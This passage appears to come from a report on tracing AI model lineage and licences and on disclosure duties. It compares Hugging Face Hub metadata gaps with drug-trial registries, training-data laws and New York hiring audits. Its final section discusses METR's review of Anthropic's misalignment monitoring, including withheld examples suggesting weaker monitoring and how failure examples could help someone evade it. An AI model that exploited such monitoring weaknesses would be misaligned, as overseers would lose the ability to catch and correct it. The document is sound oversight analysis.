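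The collection may be incomplete. The January 2025 crawl returned 1,048,575 models, exactly the number of rows an Excel worksheet holds below a header, so a spreadsheet may have cut off the list. The copy of the Hub used in HuggingBench, made a month earlier, has 1.2 million models. Whether any cutoff matters depends on how the list was sorted.

### From 31,795 chains to 131,788

Ajibode and colleagues used SemFin to fill in the missing labels and then traced chains of models from each root to its last descendants. This raised the number of traceable chains from 31,795 to 131,788. In their abstract they call this an expansion of 75.9%, but that is the share of the final chains that are new. The number of chains grew by 314%. The 53.6% they give for licence chains has the same problem, since the number of those chains more than doubled, from 60,965 to 131,356.

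The researchers took the parent names in these chains from configuration files and model cards, and SemFin only labeled the existing links. A chain became traceable when every step in it had a label. The labels help show whether developers usually quantize before or after fine-tuning, but they don't help trace a model whose owner never named a parent.

Some of the new labels look doubtful. Chains that consist only of pruning rose from 0.25% of the total to 2.53%, or from about 80 chains to 3,300. The increase may be real if owners rarely mention pruning, but a small error rate could also explain most of it. If SemFin wrongly applied the pruning label to 2% of the 100,000 added chains, that would create 2,000 false cases, more than half of the increase. Reading the files of a few hundred models with the new label could show how often it is wrong.

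For merged models, the researchers kept only the parent with the most downloads. This stops one merge from being counted several times, but it drops real ancestors. An overseer tracing a fault through these chains would miss every merge that inherited the fault from a less downloaded parent.

### Whether hidden licences conflict more often

Ajibode and colleagues also predicted the missing licences and looked for conflicts along each chain, such as a non-commercial licence followed by one that allows commercial use. The share of licence patterns with a conflict rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. They conclude that missing metadata hides many conflicts but that they are not much more common among the hidden cases.

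Those percentages count each distinct sequence of licences, or pattern, once, however many chains follow it. Before the predictions, 87 of 250 patterns contained a conflict, and afterwards 154 of 419 did. A pattern found in a single chain counts as much as Apache-2.0 throughout, which over 45,000 chains follow. The paper's list of the most common patterns allows a rough count by chain instead. After the predictions, at least 92% of chains follow a listed pattern that either has no conflict under the researchers' rules or involves a licence too vague to classify, so at most 8% can contain an identified conflict. For declared licences, the maximum is 5.5%. Both figures are upper limits, so they do not show that conflicts became more common, but either would give a buyer a very different impression from "more than a third".

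A program trained on declared licences can still predict a different mix of licences for the undeclared models if their settings and tags differ from the rest. The predicted mix did differ, with chains that had Apache-2.0 throughout falling from 59.0% of the total to 34.6%. However, the program cannot detect when an owner left the licence blank because it would have revealed a conflict. It gives that model the licence that owners of similar models declared, which in effect assumes that licences are missing at random. The small rise from 34.8% to 36.8% is not evidence for that assumption, because the calculation depends on it.

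Prediction errors can also make the result too high or too low, and they may not cancel out. Parents and children have similar configuration files, so the program will often predict the same licence for both and miss a real conflict. About a quarter of its predictions are also wrong, and a wrong prediction for either model can create a conflict that does not exist.

A more basic objection to predicting licences is that a model's owner may never have granted one, whereas a missing parent could in principle be identified. If a registry shows "Apache-2.0" because similar models use it, a company might rely on a permission that no one gave. Predicted licences can reasonably be included in statistics about the Hub, with a warning, but they should not appear in an individual model's licence field.

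### Undeclared parents in practice

None of these methods exposed Kimi K2.5 as the parent of Cursor's Composer 2. Without the model identifier that revealed the link, someone with access only to Cursor's product would have had to compare outputs, the approach with the weakest results. Kimi K2.5 was an open model, so a customer who suspected it could have compared its outputs with Composer 2's. But Cursor's later training would have made the two models agree less often, and the published tests don't show whether enough similarity would have remained to detect the link.

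The parentage of RakutenAI-3.0 should be easier to settle. Other developers have already quantized and merged its weights, so anyone with enough storage could measure how far they are from the weights of the suspected parent, DeepSeek-V3-0324. Horwitz and colleagues were able to sort models into families using one layer in their tests, so the comparison might not need the whole model. A very small distance would be strong evidence of common descent, because models that start from different random weights end up far apart. It would not by itself rule out a third model as the immediate parent of both, or an unpublished intermediate version.

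### Recording an inference as an inference

Inferred lineage is most useful for deciding which models to check. When a model turns out to have a security flaw, an overseer could test every model whose weights lie close to it, including those with a blank parent field. Each false lead would waste only one test. Registry staff could also ask a model's owner to confirm the suggested parent. Librarian Bot already sends owners suggestions based on names it finds in files. Inference can also help choose which blank entries to check by hand first, as long as nobody then treats those entries as a random sample.

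A method needs high accuracy to support accusations against model owners. Suppose a method names the right parent 94% of the time and a regulator applies it to 1,000 models with blank parent fields. Even if the method works as well on them as it did in tests, owners would face claims about the wrong parent for about 60 models. Models trained from scratch have no parent, so any in the group would add to that number.

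A registry should not write predicted parents into the `base_model` field. If it did, coverage would rise from the declared 29.6% towards 100% without any new disclosures, and readers could no longer tell which owners had disclosed their base models. Researchers would also lose the means to test new methods, because they would hide a parent that an earlier program had predicted and count it as a success when the new program predicted the same one.

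A separate field for inferred parents could record the method and its version, the date, the score and the candidates the software considered. These methods choose the best match from the candidates available, so a later reader should be able to see if the true parent was missing from the list. The entry should point to a fixed version of both sets of weights. It should also allow for several parents and for an ancestor whose exact relation is unknown.

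A correct inference can still be attached to the wrong model. HuggingBench includes four networks of facts about models and datasets for testing recommendation software. Podstawski found that in three of them, the numbers identifying the models did not match those in the rest of the benchmark. For instance, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct had 153 recorded facts, including a link to a related quantized model. Software that followed the numbering would have ignored all of them and given the model a single fact about an unrelated demonstration app.

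In the two largest networks, none of the 767,927 references to a listed model, dataset or app pointed to the correct entry. Each file passed its own checks for duplicates and valid ranges, and only matching the names across files revealed the error. After Podstawski corrected the numbering, the accuracy of the recommendations rose by up to 73%. The name check takes seconds, so a registry could run it every time it imports a batch of inferred links.

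## Reporting under legal duties and outside inspection

Software can infer a model's parent from its weights when the owner has not disclosed it. Legislators can instead require disclosure, and inspectors can read documents that the owner keeps from the public. Laws on AI documentation are too recent to provide much evidence of how well they work. But United States law has required drug companies to report many trial results since 2007, and researchers have measured how the gaps in reporting changed.

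### Trials behind American drug approvals

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, sees the results of a company's trials whether or not the company publishes them. It also posts its reviews of the drugs it approves, which gives researchers a rare chance to learn the outcomes of trials that no journal reported.

The 2007 law required sponsors to register almost all trials of drugs and devices, except those in the earliest phase, before enrolling anyone. Sponsors also had to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within 30 days of a drug's approval or face fines of up to $10,000 a day. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, compared trials from before and after the law. In the FDA's files, they found 142 trials of the effectiveness of the 37 drugs for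 neurological and psychiatric conditions that the agency approved between 2005 and 2014. They then searched for each trial on ClinicalTrials.gov and in PubMed. They classed a trial as "positive" if the FDA's reviewers thought it supported the drug and "non-positive" if the reviewers found it negative or equivocal.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 101 | 41 |
| Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov | 65 (64%) | 41 (100%) |
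| Results posted there | 10 (10%) | 41 (100%) |
| Positive trials never published | 0 of 72 | 0 of 35 |
| Non-positive trials never published | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Non-positive trials published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

All ten unpublished trials were non-positive. Zou and colleagues did not ask the companies about them, so the search may have missed one or two published articles. But careless searching cannot explain the pattern, because ten trials missed at random from the 101 would all be non-positive only about one time in a million.

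Of the 101 earlier trials, 71% were positive, compared with 79% of the 91 that were published. Leaving ten trials unpublished therefore raised the apparent success rate by eight points, even though 90% of the trials were published. The seven misleading articles added to the distortion. One reported that the drug milnacipran significantly improved pain, while the FDA's reviewers found no significant effect on pain when they analyzed it separately. If readers took all seven articles as positive, the success rate would appear to be 87%.

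After the law, every trial had a published article, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because only six of those trials were non-positive. If companies had kept withholding such trials at the old rate of 10 in 29, the chance of seeing all six published would still have been about 8%. Zou and colleagues report a much stronger result (p = 0.002), but their calculation treats the equal publication rates after the law as exact, with a confidence interval from 1 to 1, and six trials are too few to establish that. A simpler test in the same paper leaves out the equivocal trials and compares the 5 of 13 negative trials published before the law with the 5 of 5 published afterwards (p = 0.04).

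The share of trials with posted results rose from 10% to 100%. That increase is far too large to be chance, and the law specifically required posting. Nine of the 41 trials missed the 30-day deadline, but all of them eventually had results posted.

Even so, the study has no control group of similar trials that the law did not cover. Medical journals had begun to require registration a few years earlier, and campaigners were pressing companies to publish. The journals' rule could explain some of the rise in registration, though probably not the rise in posted results, since it did not require them.

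The study also covers only approved drugs. It leaves out trials of drugs that companies abandoned after bad results, which the companies may have had little reason to write up. The later group is even more selective, because its trials had to be running or yet to start in late 2007 and then lead to an approval by the end of 2014. That favours drugs that succeeded quickly, which may be why only 15% of the later trials were non-positive, compared with 29% of the earlier ones.

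These were also unusually good conditions for a reporting duty. The FDA already had a list of the trials and their results, and the company needed the FDA's approval to sell the drug. No regulator has comparable records for the models on the Hugging Face Hub.

### The European register

The EU's rules on posting trial results took full effect in 2016. Alix-Doucet and colleagues note that reporting on the EU register rose from 50% in 2018 to 84% in late 2022. These percentages count only trials whose results are known to be due, and identifying those trials depends on how well national regulators keep their records, so the rise is uncertain evidence of another success for a legal duty.

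A sponsor applies to the regulator in each country where it plans to enrol patients. That country's record appears in the public register only after the regulator enters its approval. When the trial ends, the sponsor notifies the regulator, which should mark the trial as completed and check that results appear within a year. If nobody records the end date, the results never fall due.

DeVito and Goldacre (2022), in *Trends and variation in data quality and availability*, counted some of the register's missing records by using sponsors' posted results. These results list the countries where patients took part, and each of those countries should have its own record. On December 1, 2020, the register held 26,932 of the 31,118 expected records (86.5%). France, Norway and Poland accounted for two-thirds of the missing ones. The register held only 48.7% of the expected French records, 44.9% of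 the Norwegian ones and 16.9% of the Romanian ones.

The method can check only trials with posted results, whose sponsors are probably more careful than average, so the true gaps may be larger. Figures from the regulators also suggest this. According to an earlier study that DeVito and Goldacre cite, the French regulator received more than 800 trial applications a year in 2013 and 2014. The register contained 215 French records for the two years combined.

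Missing entries can distort a ranking. Among trials registered in a single country, Romania had the highest share with results, at 70.4%. But the register held only 239 Romanian records of any kind, while a search of ClinicalTrials.gov for drug trials in Romania over the same period returned more than 1,500. The United Kingdom's rate was lower, at 53.8% of 4,057 single-country trials, but far more informative. A ranking of AI developers could mislead in the same way if it left out most of one company's models.

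Trials also sometimes end without their status being updated. Of the single-country trials that regulators entered before 2015, 36.8% were still marked "ongoing" at the end of 2020. Some trials do last that long, but the problem was concentrated in a few countries, including Spain and the Netherlands.

Results were available for 14,682 of the 37,520 trials on the register, or 39%, but this figure understates compliance because it includes trials that were still running. The EU Trials Tracker, which could count only trials with a verifiable end, put compliance at 76.5% in November 2021. DeVito and Goldacre, whose team runs the tracker, think better completion data would lower that figure. The true rate for finished trials was probably between the two.

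Regulators as well as sponsors can cause gaps in a register. In the United Kingdom, records appeared late because the regulator had too few staff to enter the data, and the register improved once it had hired more. A legal duty can therefore add a step at which a disclosure gets lost before it reaches the public record. A regulator that collects AI documentation could have the same problem.

Public tracking may have contributed to the rise from 50% to 84%, but it is hard to say how much. The tracker, which named sponsors publicly, started in 2018, the first year of the comparison. Over the same period, the European Medicines Agency reminded sponsors of their duty, the Austrian regulator contacted sponsors and then received more results, and a British parliamentary committee took evidence on the subject. Sponsors were also still getting used to a rule that had taken full effect two years before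 the comparison began.

These causes are not independent. According to DeVito and Goldacre, an association of the heads of Europe's medicines agencies announced plans to encourage reporting in response to outside pressure, some of which may have come from the tracker. The tracker also covered every sponsor at once, which leaves no untracked group for comparison, so any division of the 34 points between tracking, reminders and the law itself would be guesswork.

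An AI registry could avoid this problem by publishing its first completeness scores for a randomly chosen half of developers six months before the rest. If the first group's documentation improved more than the second's during those months, that would be good evidence that publicity works. Developers would have to know which group they were in, and the registry would have to save copies of everyone's documentation at the start.

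### Training-data summaries in California and the EU

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data publicly. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) lists among these categories the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted, private or synthetic material.

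All twelve categories concern data, so a developer could answer every one without naming a parent model. Cursor launched Composer 2 two months after the law took effect, and a summary of this kind would not have had to mention Kimi K2.5. The law may help registries fill in the dataset field, but it will do little to help them identify parent models.

The EU AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This duty has applied to newly released models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. As of December 2026, models that were on the market before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply.

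A missing summary may be a breach for a model released in September 2025 but may still be lawful for one released in May 2025. Many smaller uploads on the Hub, such as classifiers that only sort reviews into positive and negative, are not general-purpose models and need no summary. To interpret a missing summary, an overseer would need the registry to record the model's release date and whether the duty covers the model, and developers may dispute whether it does.

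Early filings contain little that would help anyone trace a dataset. OpenAI's Californian disclosure, as Orr describes it, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A copyright holder cannot tell from this whether the training data includes a particular work, and an overseer investigating a contaminated dataset could not tell whether OpenAI's models were trained on it.

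A registry that recorded only whether a summary existed would count that disclosure as complete. It also needs, at least, to distinguish datasets that a developer names from data it describes only in general terms, as Longpre and colleagues did in their study of downloads. Otherwise, a law could raise coverage to 100% without making any more datasets traceable.

Orr calls early compliance "broad and vague at best". That judgement is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece that describes only one filing in detail. Orr also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers' openness and found training data to be among the most opaque topics. The index appeared in December 2025, a month before AB 2013 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline for judging later filings but not as evidence of how developers responded to the law.

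Orr argues that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to keep quiet about what they trained on. A developer that used pirated books could give a plaintiff evidence by listing its datasets, while one with clean licences loses little by doing so. If so, the omissions are not random, and the vaguest summaries may cover the data that outsiders most need to check. The law reduces this effect only if somebody enforces a minimum level of detail.

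That level is still in dispute. xAI sued over AB 2013, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. Trade secrecy is a reasonable concern for a carefully assembled private collection, but a weaker reason to withhold the name of a public dataset that any competitor can download.

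Orr objects more generally that even a full list of datasets would not explain why a developer chose them. For instance, developers run their own web crawlers, and the public does not know how these choose which pages to collect. Crawlers can favour older, well-linked pages in English, and a list of contents would not reveal the decisions behind that. This gap matters to someone who wants to contest those decisions, but it matters less for tracing. An overseer who learns that a dataset contains stolen medical records needs the names of the models trained on it, whatever the developers' reasons for using it.

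Developers may also struggle to give a traceable account of data they did not collect, since the audit of 29,000 dataset descriptions found that very few named someone accountable, an origin and a reference.

### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is an earlier test of compulsory disclosure about algorithms. The city enacted it in 2021, and it took effect in 2023. The law requires employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote to have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify job applicants.

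For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for posted audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The count does not show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software. Others may have used it but decided that it fell outside the law's definition, which depends partly on how much the software influences the final decision. The law lets employers make that judgement themselves and does not require them to publish it, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one in breach. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance".

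The compliance rate could be anywhere from 4.6%, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that posted an audit. Better searching would not narrow this range much, because employers have not disclosed anywhere whether the law required them to post one.

The audits that employers did post may also be unrepresentative. Auditors report an impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the posted audits had ratios above that. Most hiring tools may perform that well, but an employer with a bad result could also stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern. The pattern resembles that of drug trials before 2007, but nobody has a file of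 the unpublished audit results.

A posted audit can omit a lot. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Employers may exclude some past data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the choice. So two employers could both comply and publish figures that are not comparable.

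The simplest remedy for null compliance is to require every employer to file, whether or not it uses a covered tool. A short statement that an employer uses none, with a reason, would separate most exemptions from breaches and give inspectors a specific claim to test. The same would work for model lineage if developers had to either name a parent model or declare that the model was "trained from scratch". They could no longer leave the parent field blank and let readers assume there was no parent, and comparing weights could sometimes prove a declaration false.

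### What inspectors saw in Anthropic's private report

An inspector with access to private documents can compare them directly with what a company publishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this in October 2026 with a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger that the company's models could cause a catastrophe. The public version, dated August, omits some material from the internal version but has a long appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, including how it tests the monitoring and the important limitations. A program checking whether the report covers monitoring would find that it does.

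Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version for METR. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they put less weight on the company's safeguards and training.

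The withheld examples pointed to weaker monitoring than the published evidence did, so a reader who assumed that the hidden material resembled the rest would have been too optimistic. This could have happened without bad faith on Anthropic's part. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two general reasons for not publishing all of the company's safety information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. An example of failed monitoring is useful to someone who wants to evade it, so a company that withheld information purely for security would tend to leave out evidence of weaknesses rather than strengths.

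This is one case, from a lightweight review of one section of one company's report, so it cannot show how often withheld material is worse than published material, or by how much. Anthropic also chose to let METR read the internal version, and companies that refuse such access may have more to hide or may just be more cautious.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor edits after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, the published ones are a selected sample, and readers cannot know how many unfavourable ones never appeared. Under an arrangement announced five days before the review came out, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's and gave up the veto, but kept the right to make narrow redactions.

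A larger assessment in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

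Anthropic's fullest defence of redaction concerns this November assessment, not the October finding about monitoring. In a letter of December 4, 2026 to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The concession is fair, but legislators must still rely on METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

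The public and private versions of the August report also described this speed-up differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentator's article (Brinsa, 2026), reports that the public version gave it as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

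The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but left out the uncertainty. That omission is small unless a decision depends on which side of a threshold the estimate falls on, as one might have here. The nonprofit METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

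Inspection can also reveal models that no public registry would list. Brinsa reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when new models became available to most of Anthropic's staff. The contents page of the public *Risk Report* identifies one model only as "Model 2". A crawler could not connect that label to a parent, a dataset or a later release, but an inspector with the company's internal records might.

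METR handles gaps in its reports more carefully than most registries handle theirs. It opens each report by stating whether the company removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where noted. The November assessment instead includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot see the removed evidence, but they know that it exists, who removed it and that an outsider has read it, none of which they can learn from an empty metadata field.
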